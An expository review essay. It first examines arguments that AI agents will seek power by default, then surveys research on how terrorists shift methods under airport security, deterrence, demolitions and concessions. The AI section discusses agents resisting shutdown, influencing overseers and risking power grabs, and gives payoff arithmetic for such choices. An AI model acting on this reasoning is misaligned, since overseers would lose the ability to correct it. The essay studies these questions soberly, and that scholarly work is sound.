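Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis that AI systems will seek power. Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of final outcomes with a probability for each. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. An expected utility maximiser with a randomly generated goal is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and is almost certain to choose it if its range of lotteries is wider in every direction.

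Survival usually counts as power in this sense. An agent that stays in operation can always do nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, and it can also do other things. Free information counts too, because the agent can ignore it.

Gallow had objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the result also applies when gaining power requires some sacrifice, because an agent that prefers a more powerful position will accept some risk to reach it. For illustration, suppose an agent values its present position at 0.6, a more powerful one at 0.7, and a failed attempt at 0. It should make the attempt if the chance of failure is below 1 − 0.6/0.7, or about 14%.

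Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, which often makes it impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, shown here with four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a one in three chance of each of the others. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving a one in six chance of each of the others.

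An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. It prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected value of 1, because boosting a good one would give it only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It prefers to boost the good outcome, which gives it 1/2, because ruling out a bad one would give it only 1/3. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent this is can't predict its choice, even with a general ranking of positions by power.

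An agent's choices are easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position serves any goal better, so easily pleased and demanding agents both want absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, its present position is worth 0.2, and a failed attempt to gain power is worth 0. The agent should accept up to an 80% chance of failure. If its present position is worth 0.95, it should accept no more than a 5% chance.

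Convergence therefore predicts best for a dissatisfied agent far more capable than everyone around it. Tarsney thinks it may predict relatively little in a world more like ours, where even the most powerful individuals are far from absolute power and seeking more is risky.

### From useful to pursued, and from pursued to catastrophic

Gallow and Thorstad both point out that Bostrom's thesis combines a claim about what would help an agent with a claim about what the agent will do. Being a billionaire would help Gallow to achieve many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because the money isn't worth the time. Thorstad separates three claims:

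1. *Goal realization.* Some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit.* They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The gap between the first and second claims also appears in the payoff formula for a forbidden act, $wq - pc$. If power would help an agent, $wq$ is above zero, but the agent seeks power only if $wq$ is greater than $pc$. The formula also leaves out the possibility that an agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one of them. Thorstad, for example, would find money useful but cares about other people, fairness and the law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of capture.

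The third claim is stronger still. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are broadly sympathetic to the worry about AI, make a similar point about nation-states: a state can seek power without wanting to destroy its competitors, since it may care at least a little about people who live elsewhere. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. In Tarsney's example, a group of meek friends is ordering pizza, and each of them has complete control of the toppings because the others would go along with any suggestion. Agents that want different things and won't defer to each other are more likely to compete for control.

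A common argument for the third claim is that developers may build badly misaligned systems without noticing. Researchers trained one simple agent to open chests with keys, and in settings with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they would be large enough in a system that understands human values. OpenAI's GPT-4o, when asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to speed up its research by giving everyone tumours. This shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave while pursuing a goal, since people sometimes act against moral objections they recognise.

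Finally, Thorstad objects to counting goals at all. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but this person was never equally likely to become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more possible rankings that favor crime without making the person any more dangerous. Thorstad argues that an AI system that learns values reasonably well, from reasonably good training, would be in a similar position.

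### Replies from defenders

One reply is to make the theorems depend less on perfect agents and arbitrary goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result from optimal agents to "retargetable" ones, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them towards different outcomes. Reinforcement learning systems plausibly qualify if they optimise the reward they were trained on. But the result still concerns most settings of the reward function, which may not include the one developers deliberately choose.

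Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered only goals compatible with an agent's training, rather than all conceivable goals. They argued that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad, because goals that fit the training equally well may still differ in situations the training didn't cover. However, Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that the argument assumes training produces a goal of this kind, and that no experiment supports this assumption.

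Clark's own answer to Gallow considers goals one at a time instead of drawing them at random. When an agent regards a goal as settled and needs time to achieve it, people who can revoke the goal or switch the agent off might do so before it succeeds. Other things being equal, the agent does better if they are less likely to intervene. This is true of each such goal, so the argument doesn't depend on how goals are distributed.

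Because the argument is this general, it doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Clark concedes that direction without magnitude yields "an incentive, not a prediction". An agent might make intervention less likely by removing the people who could intervene, but it might also do so by obeying them, influencing them or making itself indispensable, depending on the drawbacks of each option. An observer who saw only obedience couldn't tell whether the agent shared its developers' goals or obeyed because the other options had greater drawbacks.

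Tarsney adds that precise probabilities may not matter, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is ample reason for concern. That is a good reason to take precautions, but it doesn't help predict what a particular agent will do, which depends on its goals, abilities and circumstances.

### What observation could check

The argument from strange goals to power-seeking depends on several assumptions about the agent, and researchers could look for evidence against each of them in a real system:

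| Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A lasting goal guides the agent's actions | It pursues different outcomes when only the wording of its task changes |
| Its preferences are consistent, and it can compare any two outcomes | It chooses in circles, or keeps declining to trade one outcome against another |
| It cares about the distant future | It ignores threats to anything beyond its current task |
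| It understands what would help or hinder its goal | It behaves the same way whether or not it knows that shutdown would ruin its work |
| Nothing else it values outweighs the gain in power | It refuses to break rules even when doing so would help its goal a great deal |
| It regards human correction as a loss | It seeks correction when it is unsure what people want |

The second assumption is less secure than Omohundro suggested. Bostrom points out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone able to exploit them. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility but is sceptical of the usual argument that sufficiently optimised agents must do so. Developers might also break the assumption on purpose. Clark describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents with incomplete preferences, to which the argument for power-seeking wouldn't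 apply.

Developers could also try to build an agent that violates the last assumption. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may prefer to let people override it, because it can learn something from their decision about what it should be doing. Clark excludes such agents from the argument and acknowledges that researchers dispute how common agents with settled goals are.

Seeing an agent resist shutdown once wouldn't confirm instrumental convergence, because a language model might be imitating stories about threatened machines in its training data. To check, researchers could vary whether shutdown interferes with the agent's task. If another copy will finish the work, an agent that wants only to see it finished has little reason to resist. An agent that resists just as hard in that case is not protecting itself for the sake of the task, so its behaviour would be poor evidence for instrumental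 convergence.

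## How extremists change methods and targets when attacks are made harder

When a government protects one kind of target, it tests the prediction that committed attackers will switch to methods or targets that are now easier by comparison, which is called substitution. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) calls such measures defensive, because they make an attack harder or less likely to succeed. Proactive measures are attempts to capture or kill the attackers.

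Aircraft hijackings offer a good test, because security at American airports changed abruptly in early 1973.

### The end of the hijacking wave

Between 1968 and 1972 there were 124 hijackings of American airliners, including failed attempts. In January 1973 airlines had to start searching all passengers and hand luggage for weapons, and in February the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. There was one hijacking in 1973 and ten in the next three years.

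In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes tested whether the risks hijackers faced could explain this pattern. The study compared the number of hijackings per quarter and the time between hijackings with the chance of capture, the chance that a captured hijacker would go to prison, and the length of sentences. Hijackings became rarer as each of these three risks rose. Landes estimates that if police had caught 80% of hijackers throughout 1968–1972, instead of about 45%, there would have been 68 to 78 fewer hijackings, a reduction of 55% to 63%.

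A change in fashion seems to explain only a small part of the decline in American hijackings. Landes used the number of hijackings abroad as a measure of the fashion, and found that halving it in the peak years would have prevented only 15% to 19% of American hijackings. If American capture rates and sentences were linked with hijackings at home only by a coincidence of timing, they should also have predicted hijackings abroad, but they did not.

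Landes estimated the effect of the 1973 measures by using data up to 1972 to forecast how many hijackings would have occurred over the next four years without them. The forecast exceeded the 11 hijackings that took place by 41 to 67, although one passage of the paper gives the upper figure as 60. Screening before boarding accounts for about 55% of the difference, and a higher chance of capture once a hijacking was under way accounts for the rest.

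The effect of penalties is harder to isolate because judges imposed sentences averaging almost 30 years between 1972 and 1974, while security was also improving. The link between sentences and hijackings also appears in data from before universal screening, but airlines were already checking some passengers by then.

Most of these hijackers did not have extreme goals. Until 1972 they mainly wanted a free trip to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. As news spread of how Cuba treated hijackers, the share trying to get there fell from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972. Another group demanded ransom and a parachute. The first disappeared with $200,000, the next 17 failed, and by the end of 1972 nobody was trying it any more. Landes even found some response to the growing risks among hijackers whom courts sent to mental institutions. They made up 15 of the 60 hijackers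 caught before 1973 and 2 of the 12 caught afterwards, so their share did not grow as the risks did, although 12 people are too few to be sure.

### What replaced hijackings

Landes counted only hijackings, so the study could not show whether would-be hijackers did something else instead. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for such substitution in quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which the number of attacks of each type depends on the recent numbers of all types. They tested whether these numbers shifted after each of six policies began.

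After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges became more common. Kidnappings and sieges give attackers hostages to bargain with, as hijackings do, so they are plausible replacements. After the United States fortified its embassies, sieges fell in the long run and assassinations rose. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to firms that economise on scarce resources and switch methods when one kind of attack starts to require more of them.

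Some types of attack rose and fell together. Metal detectors, for example, also seem to have reduced incidents involving diplomats. Protecting one target can make another safer, so an observer needs data on past attacks to know which types are substitutes.

This evidence has the usual weakness of before-and-after comparisons, because other things also changed in the 1970s. But a rise in other attacks is better evidence of choice than a fall in hijackings, since hijackings could fall just because searches stopped armed passengers who had not been deterred.

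### Did terrorists stop hijacking?

*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) separates hijackers with terrorist aims from the rest. It analyses 826 attempts around the world between 1947 and 1985, and classes an attempt as terrorist if the hijackers made political, economic, religious or social demands. Its statistical model estimates the hazard of a new attempt, which is roughly the chance of one on a given day if none has happened since the last.

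Metal detectors, the agreement with Cuba, and police at American passenger checkpoints were all introduced within a month of each other in early 1973, so Dugan and colleagues could not separate their effects. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect, converted into percentages.

| Type of hijacking | Attempts | Change in hazard after early 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% |
| Flights from the United States | 265 | −80% |
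| Flights from elsewhere | 556 | −48% |
| Without terrorist aims | 700 | −63% |
| With terrorist aims | 123 | −47% (not statistically significant) |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies reduced hijackings without terrorist aims but not those with them. Yet they estimate that terrorist hijackings fell by 47%, a large effect that is not statistically significant mainly because there were few such hijackings. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. The difference between the two groups of hijackers is not significant either, and Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that it gives their hypothesis only weak support. Their results therefore need not contradict Enders and Sandler, whose terrorism data showed a fall in hijackings.

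Where the hijackings began may explain the difference better than the hijackers' motives do. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the new measures were strictest. Other countries introduced metal detectors gradually, at dates missing from the study's data. The estimated fall in terrorist hijackings is almost the same as the fall in hijackings of all flights from outside the United States, as we would expect if terrorists responded like other hijackers and mostly used airports where less had changed.

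Even so, terrorists may not define success as the study did. It used the official American definition, under which a hijacking succeeds if the hijackers take control of the plane, reach their destination and escape immediate arrest or death. By that definition, the attacks of September 11, 2001 would count as failures. Someone who hijacks a plane to live in Cuba gains nothing if he is arrested on landing, so a higher risk of capture lowers his chance of success. But a group that wants publicity can get it even if its members go to prison. Dugan and colleagues suggest that a group may put publicity for its grievances ahead of the consequences for individual members.

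These studies are therefore more consistent with each other than their main results suggest. Landes mostly studied people who wanted transport or money, and many of them apparently gave up, as the casual agent in the payoff example does. Enders and Sandler studied terrorist campaigns, which switched to other methods, as the committed agent does. Dugan and colleagues' estimates are too imprecise to show that terrorists ignored the new obstacles.

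Hijackers also seem to have copied successful hijackings. Dugan and colleagues describe a study by Robert Holden of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, in which each successful hijacking for ransom led to an average of two further attempts and unsuccessful ones led to none. In their own data, new attempts became more likely after several successes close together, though they found this effect only for hijackings in general and not for terrorist hijackings.

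### Why protected targets attract suicide attacks

Extremists can also substitute one form of conflict for another. *A transformation of political violence?* (Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri, 2026) examines substitution between terrorism and civil war. The political scientist David Laitin and the economist Eli Berman ask, more narrowly, why some rebels use suicide attacks when most rely on guerrilla warfare.

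Suicide attacks are rare because each one loses the group a committed member, often one it has spent time training. Berman and Laitin (2005) argue in *Hard Targets* that this loss is worthwhile only when a target is hard, meaning that its defences make an ordinary attack likely to fail or the attacker unlikely to escape. An attacker who dies also can't be captured and give the authorities information about the rest of the group.

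An invented example shows how hardening a target can change a group's choice between ordinary and suicide attacks. Suppose the group values a successful attack at 10, a member's death at −4, and a member's capture at −15. Against a soft target, an ordinary attack has a 0.8 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of capture, and a suicide attack has a 0.9 chance of success. Against a hard target, the ordinary attack's chance of success falls to 0.3 and its chance of capture rises to 0.6, while the suicide attack's chance of success falls to 0.6.

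| Target | Ordinary attack | Suicide attack |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Hard | 3 − 9 = −6 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

Better defences help by reducing the group's possible gain from 6.5 to 2. They also lead the group to prefer a method that is certain to kill the attacker.

Berman and Laitin first tested this idea by comparing countries. Civil wars are more common in poor, mountainous places, where armies are weak and guerrillas can hide. Doubling a country's income per person reduces its probability of civil war by 8 to 10 percentage points. Suicide attacks are about as likely in richer, flatter countries as in poor, mountainous ones. This fits the theory, because richer states can defend targets better.

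Berman and Laitin also found that 89.9% of suicide attacks were aimed at people of a different religion from the attackers, whereas only 18.4% of civil wars were fought mainly across a religious divide. Their explanation is that guards find it harder to pick out attackers who look like the people they are protecting. This makes people of the attackers' own religion softer targets, whom rebels can kill without a suicide attack. Berman and Laitin argue against explaining the pattern by hatred of other religions or by a belief that God rewards those who kill unbelievers. People of different religions usually live together peacefully, which would be surprising if many believed in such a reward.

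These comparisons are suggestive at best. Israel suffered 100 of the attacks in the sample, so one conflict strongly influences the results. Income and religion are also indirect measures of how well a target is defended. In *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (2008), Berman and Laitin use data on individual attacks in Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon, and find that groups chose suicide attacks against better-defended targets. This is a more direct test, because it compares targets within the same region.

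### How costly sacrifices screen out defectors

A group facing a hard target has a reason to use suicide attacks but may not be able to carry them out. Several people have to know about each operation, and any of them could expose it. Berman and Laitin argue that finding people who won't defect is a bigger problem than finding people willing to die.

Their solution comes from the economist Laurence Iannaccone's theory of religious sects as clubs. Where the state provides little, a religious community may run schools, clinics and welfare services for its members. It wants to exclude people who would take these benefits and contribute nothing, so it demands sacrifices that would otherwise be pointless, such as years of full-time religious study or strict rules about dress. Suppose membership is worth 10 to someone with few other prospects and 4 to someone with a good career outside. If each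 of them loses 6 by making the sacrifices, only the first will join.

The same sacrifices would make a violent group more secure. Those who join have shown that they value membership highly and have more to lose if the group expels them. On this account, rules that outsiders may find irrational are useful because they demand sacrifice. The theory was originally about peaceful radical religious groups, which are the majority. Berman's earlier research on ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel found that larger subsidies to the community led to greater sacrifices, with men spending over ten years longer in religious seminaries.

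The theory predicts that violent groups that provide social services will be deadlier than those that don't. Berman and Laitin find this in their Middle Eastern data, for both suicide attacks and other attacks. They emphasise that, among three organisations with similar beliefs about holy war, Hamas and Hezbollah provided services and carried out deadlier suicide attacks than Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which provided none. This is evidence against the idea that theology alone explains how deadly a group is. But three cases can't isolate the effect of services, since Hamas and Hezbollah were also larger and had more popular support.

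The main objection is that the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka carried out the second-largest number of suicide attacks in the sample, yet they were a nominally atheist organisation, not a religious club. Berman and Laitin acknowledge the anomaly. The Tigers may have found another way to ensure their members' loyalty. If so, costly sacrifice could still matter, but it would not require religion or welfare services. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure what secular groups demand of their recruits before looking at how many attacks the groups carry out. Otherwise they could assume that any effective group had a hidden way of screening its recruits.

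The theory can identify conditions that favour a method, but some groups in those conditions still don't use it. The Irish Republican Army, for example, faced a strong state and a religious divide, but did not use suicide attacks, which Berman and Laitin define as attacks that almost certainly kill the attacker if they succeed.

### Matching attackers to targets

A group that cares about success and has a limited number of capable recruits should also save them for the targets it values most, much as a firm gives its best staff the most valuable work. The model therefore predicts that better-educated attackers will tend to go to more important targets.

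Berman and Laitin report that suicide attackers are on average better educated than recruits to rural insurgencies. This is consistent with groups choosing capable people for difficult attacks, but Berman and Laitin instead infer that these attackers understand and relate to their leaders' ideology. If so, they may simply have been more willing to volunteer. A direct test of whether groups choose attackers by ability would compare the people one group sends to different targets.

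As long as someone else makes the assignments, the prediction doesn't depend on whether the attackers are acting from devotion, grief or a wish for revenge. A group's choices can therefore fit the rational choice model better than its members' do.

### Did total violence fall?

This evidence does not show that protecting targets reduces violence overall. A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime policies. On average, tighter security led to about 6.3 fewer hijackings per time period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant.

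That result doesn't prove that every prevented hijacking led to another attack, because a modest change in the total could easily go undetected. The five studies also cover much the same years and aren't independent of one another, and none evaluates security introduced since 2001. Public Safety Canada reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures in general.

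Landes estimated that screening cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million, in 1974 dollars, for each hijacking it prevented. If some of the people it stopped carried out other attacks instead, the cost per attack prevented was higher.

The number of attacks can also be misleading, because a method that attackers consider second best may be worse for their victims. In an article from the NSF, the American science-funding agency, Sandler concludes that when terrorists avoided fortified buildings and attacked people instead, they may have carried out fewer attacks, but people suffered more harm.

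## How extremists respond to punishment and concessions

Airport searches and fortified embassies make attacks less likely to succeed. Governments also threaten to punish attackers, and sometimes offer them or their supporters concessions for staying peaceful. Longer prison sentences may have helped to reduce hijackings, but most hijackers weren't fanatics. In the payoff example, doubling the penalty for capture stopped the casual agent but made almost no difference to the committed one. If real extremists are like the committed agent, governments need to threaten or offer something other than a longer or shorter prison sentence.

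### What a threat needs

A threat of punishment deters people only if they know about it and believe that the government can and will carry it out. They must value what they would lose more than what they expect to gain. They must also expect the government to spare them if they comply, or they have no reason to. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) therefore treats deterrence as a bargain that combines a threat with an offer.

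Extremists can understand and believe a threat, but it is hard to find one that would deter them, because someone who ranks a cause far above life and liberty won't abandon it to save either. If an extremist group and a government want exactly opposite things, the government also has nothing to offer, because no outcome is better for both than continuing to fight.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American officials and scholars concluded that deterrence would not work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva identify three arguments for this view. The first is that terrorists are irrational. The second, from the political scientist Robert Pape, is that many are willing to die and so fear no punishment. The third, from Richard Betts, is that terrorists have no "return address" at which a government could retaliate.

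Trager and Zagorcheva reply that deterrence doesn't require full rationality, only that costs and benefits influence decisions enough. They consider attackers' strong motivation the most serious problem, but argue that governments can threaten things other than the attacker's life, and people other than the attacker.

### Threatening the cause

Suppose a group could raise its chance of winning a local conflict by 5 percentage points by training foreign militants in return for money. A powerful state threatens to respond by helping the group's local enemy, which would cut that chance by 20 points. The group thinks there is a 40% chance that the state will find out and act, so the expected loss is 8 points. This is more than the 5 points it would gain, so it should refuse the deal. This is true however much the group cares about the conflict, because caring more increases the gain and the loss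 in the same proportion. The state can also help the enemy without finding any of the group's members, which partly answers Betts.

Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist group in the southern Philippines that had let foreign militants train in its camps. In 2000 the Philippine army overran the group's main base, but the group kept fighting. After September 11 the United States threatened to list it as a terrorist organisation. In November 2002 the group promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, a militant network in Southeast Asia. It later gave the army intelligence about other armed groups in its territory.

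When a group does nothing, it is usually hard to tell whether a threat deterred it or it never wanted to act. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that this case avoids the problem, because the group had worked with al-Qaida before and the pressure on it increased because of events elsewhere. But the group was already in peace talks and had condemned the September 11 attacks, so it may have been moving away from al-Qaida anyway. Even after the promise, American officials were still warning in 2003 that the region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah.

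Threats of this kind may limit violence without ending it. In 1996 an Israeli bombardment drove about 400,000 Lebanese from their homes. Afterwards the Lebanese movement Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah still went on fighting Israeli forces in southern Lebanon. Trager and Zagorcheva judged the agreement generally successful, but it didn't last, and the two sides went to war a few months after their article appeared.

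### Supporters, money and justification

Financiers, suppliers and sympathetic states can be easier to deter than attackers, and Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening them early, when success is still uncertain. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 0.7 chance of succeeding. The attack's chance of success is about 0.17 at the start and 0.7 just before the last stage. If the chance of capture is 0.4, deterring a financier who puts a weight of 10 on the cause takes a penalty of just over 4 at the start, but more than 17.5 before the last stage. For someone who puts a weight of 1,000 on the cause, even the early threshold is about 420.

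Denial can also affect a group's supporters. Kirchofer, in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, cites Audrey Kurth Cronin's argument that a terrorist group is sustained by what its sympathisers see as successes, even if these bring it no closer to its overall aim. A group whose attacks repeatedly fail might therefore also lose support.

Governments can also challenge the justification for violence by trying to convince militants, or the people whose approval they want, that their own religion or ideology forbids an attack. Alex Wilner, who wrote *Deterring Rational Fanatics* (2015), calls this delegitimisation. Community opinion seems to matter. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth, 2012) mentions an Armenian group that quickly reduced its attacks after Armenians abroad stopped supporting it. But those supporters changed their own minds, so the case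 doesn't show that a government could have persuaded them.

### British measures in Northern Ireland

These arguments depend heavily on single cases. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009), in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, compared six measures that Britain took against Irish republicans, who wanted Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom. They used a hazard model, like the one in the hijacking study, to estimate whether the risk of a new attack changed after each measure. The data ran from 1969 to 1992. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the risk rose after three measures, fell after one and showed no clear change after two:

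- *Higher risk:* internment, in which the authorities detained nearly 2,000 suspects; a policy of treating jailed militants as criminals instead of political prisoners, while making local police responsible for security; and the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar.
- *Lower risk:* Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops.
- *No clear change:* two other measures, one of them a 36-hour curfew during which soldiers searched homes.

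Backlash is an increase in violence caused by a measure meant to reduce it. The best-known example is internment in Northern Ireland. *Internment and its calamitous fallout*, in the Irish Echo, reports that the conflict killed 31 people in 1971 before internment began on August 9, and 35 more by the end of that month. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, since the government introduced internment because violence was already serious.

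Operation Motorman, the one apparent success, began in July 1972, in the deadliest year of the conflict. Attacks often decline after a peak, so they might have fallen anyway. Having so many troops on the streets also makes attacks harder to carry out, so the operation may have worked by denial rather than by fear of punishment.

Harm to innocent people, a common explanation for backlash among researchers, fits internment but not all the results. The risk of attacks rose after the Gibraltar shootings, even though the soldiers shot only IRA members. It didn't clearly change after the curfew, which affected everyone in the area.

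### House demolitions

During the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, the Israeli army demolished houses for two reasons. Punitive demolitions destroyed the homes of suicide attackers and other people the army linked to violence. Precautionary demolitions cleared land near borders, settlements and roads, regardless of who lived there. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) used this difference to compare selective with indiscriminate measures.

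The study used records of 628 punitive demolitions between 2000 and 2005, 1,172 precautionary ones from 2004 and 2005, and the home towns of 150 suicide attackers. It tested whether demolitions in a district predicted how many suicide attackers came from that district the following month. The model allowed for lasting differences between districts and for changes in violence from year to year.

| | Punitive | Precautionary |
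|---|---|---|
| Change in attackers for each extra house | −6% | +5% |
| One standard deviation, in houses per district per month | 2 | 8 |
| Change in attackers for one standard deviation | −11.7% | +48.7% |

The standard deviation measures how much the number of demolitions usually varied. Precautionary demolitions seem to have a much larger effect in the last row mainly because that row compares the effect of eight precautionary demolitions with the effect of two of the other kind. Per house, the two effects are about the same size.

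The precautionary result is also less secure. It excludes Rafah, on the Egyptian border, where the army destroyed 619 houses in 2004. When Benmelech and colleagues include Rafah, or analyse towns instead of districts, the estimate is still positive but no longer statistically significant.

The result for punitive demolitions is less likely to be a coincidence of timing. Only 20 of the 628 demolitions closely followed an attack from the same place. The dates of the others depended largely on how long the army took to identify a suspect and get permission. Attacks in one month also didn't predict demolitions in the next.

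Punishing relatives is one of the few threats that can matter to someone who plans to die, and Israeli officials describe families who reported a relative's plans in order to save their home. But a calculating attacker should respond to the policy, which applied everywhere. The estimated drop in suicide attacks was confined to the district of the demolition and faded after about a month. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted, or that walking past a ruined house humiliates people into inaction. They studied only suicide attacks, so they can't rule out that militants switched to other methods.

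Calling these demolitions "selective" is questionable too, because they leave an attacker's family homeless. Human rights organisations argue that the policy is a war crime because it punishes innocent people. According to The New Republic, an Israeli military committee opposed the demolitions partly on moral grounds, although most of the military and security professionals involved wanted to continue them.

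### Why punishment can backfire

Indiscriminate measures can weaken the incentive to stay peaceful, because deterrence depends on treating people who attack worse than people who don't. If soldiers detain every young man in a district, staying out of the conflict no longer protects him, and joining an armed group may seem no more dangerous. Such measures also create grievances that help groups recruit, and make people less confident that the government will treat them fairly if they cooperate. Benmelech and colleagues found that more suicide attackers came from districts after curfews were imposed there, which fits this account.

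A group may also attack *because* it wants the government to retaliate. Punishment then counts as a benefit in the payoff formula, and a harsher response makes the attack more attractive. Trager and Zagorcheva cite a study by Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter in which Palestinian extremists often attacked when peace seemed closest. The extremists may have hoped that retaliation would win moderates over to their side. Kydd and Walter explain the attacks slightly differently, as giving each side information about whether it could trust the other. On either account, an attack that provokes a backlash can be consistent with rational choice, because the attackers may have planned for the backlash.

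Indiscriminate violence doesn't always backfire, at least at first. Dugan and Chenoweth cite Jason Lyall's finding that such violence in Chechnya reduced insurgent attacks by about 24% over three months. They also cite Karen Rasler's finding that repression during the Iranian Revolution reduced protests in the short run and increased them later. Researchers who follow events for only a month or two could therefore conclude that repression had deterred unrest when it had only delayed it.

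### Rewards for staying peaceful

Dugan and Chenoweth point out that a rational agent compares violence with the alternative, so a government can also make the alternative better. In the earlier formula, doing nothing was worth 0. Now suppose the government offers a concession that would deliver a share $g$ of what the agent wants, and the agent thinks there is a chance $r$ that the government will keep its word. If attacking would forfeit the concession, the agent attacks only when

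$$wq - pc > wgr$$

Attacking is worth 496 to the committed agent, given the weight of the cause $w$, the chance of success $q$, the chance of capture $p$ and the cost of capture $c$. A concession that delivers 60% of the goal, with a 90% chance that the government keeps its word, is worth 540, so the agent stops. If that chance is only 50%, the concession is worth 300 and the agent attacks.

A concession can succeed where a penalty fails because the concession's value to the agent grows with $w$, while the cost of capture does not. This assumes that the agent will accept part of its goal and that the offer doesn't offend a sacred value. Smaller concessions may be enough if defences are good. For example, when an attack's chance of success falls to 0.1, attacking is worth 96, while an offer of a fifth of the goal with a 50% chance of delivery is worth 100.

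The government also needs to be able to withdraw what it gives. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that releasing prisoners often gives the government no further influence over a group, because highly motivated members don't fear being captured again.

To test the effect of rewards, Dugan and Chenoweth compared Israeli actions towards Palestinians with the number of Palestinian attacks in the following month. They covered June 1987 to December 2004, except for 1993, for which the attack data are missing. They used software to find government actions in 243,448 Reuters articles, and research assistants checked the results by hand, correcting about 30% of them. The final database contained 6,070 actions, over 90% of them directed at Palestinians. The researchers rated each action on a scale from full concessions to deadly repression. Their analysis included 1,208 attacks and controlled for the number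 of attacks in each of the previous four months.

| Monthly average | First intifada (1987–1993) | Oslo peace process (1993–2000) | Second intifada (2000–2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian attacks | 7.7 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Repressive actions | 14.4 | 12.9 | 29.9 |
| Conciliatory actions | 4.0 | 10.2 | 8.1 |

Total repression didn't predict fewer attacks in any period. During the second intifada, each additional repressive action in a month predicted about 2% more attacks the following month, and each additional conciliatory action predicted about 5% fewer. Religious groups such as Hamas carried out most of the attacks in those years, so Dugan and Chenoweth infer that such groups may be more sensitive to Palestinian opinion than people often suppose.

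The evidence for concessions is weaker in the other two periods, when a few conciliatory actions predicted *more* attacks and larger numbers predicted a decline. For the first intifada, the estimates imply that attacks peaked at about 7 conciliatory actions a month and would fall below the level expected with no concessions only above about 15. For the Oslo period, those figures were about 12 and 25. Israel averaged 4 actions a month in the first intifada and 10 in the Oslo period, so in a typical month a few more concessions would have predicted more attacks.

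Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that making only a few gestures seemed insincere or encouraged militants to demand more, while sustained concessions were credible. In the formula, $r$ would rise as the government kept its promises. But other scholars argue that concessions make a government look weak, and the initial rise in attacks also fits their view.

The effect of concessions also seems to depend on who benefits. In the second intifada, the clearest reductions in attacks followed measures that helped Palestinians in general, such as lifting a curfew. In the first intifada, concessions to particular militants, such as prisoner releases, often preceded more attacks. Dugan and Chenoweth argue that general concessions reward people for staying peaceful and can reduce public support for armed groups, whereas releasing militants may reward violence.

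The counts are crude, however, because praising Palestinians and withdrawing from a town each count as one conciliatory action. Israel also took at least one repressive action every month, so the study can't show what conciliation would achieve on its own.

### Separating cause from timing

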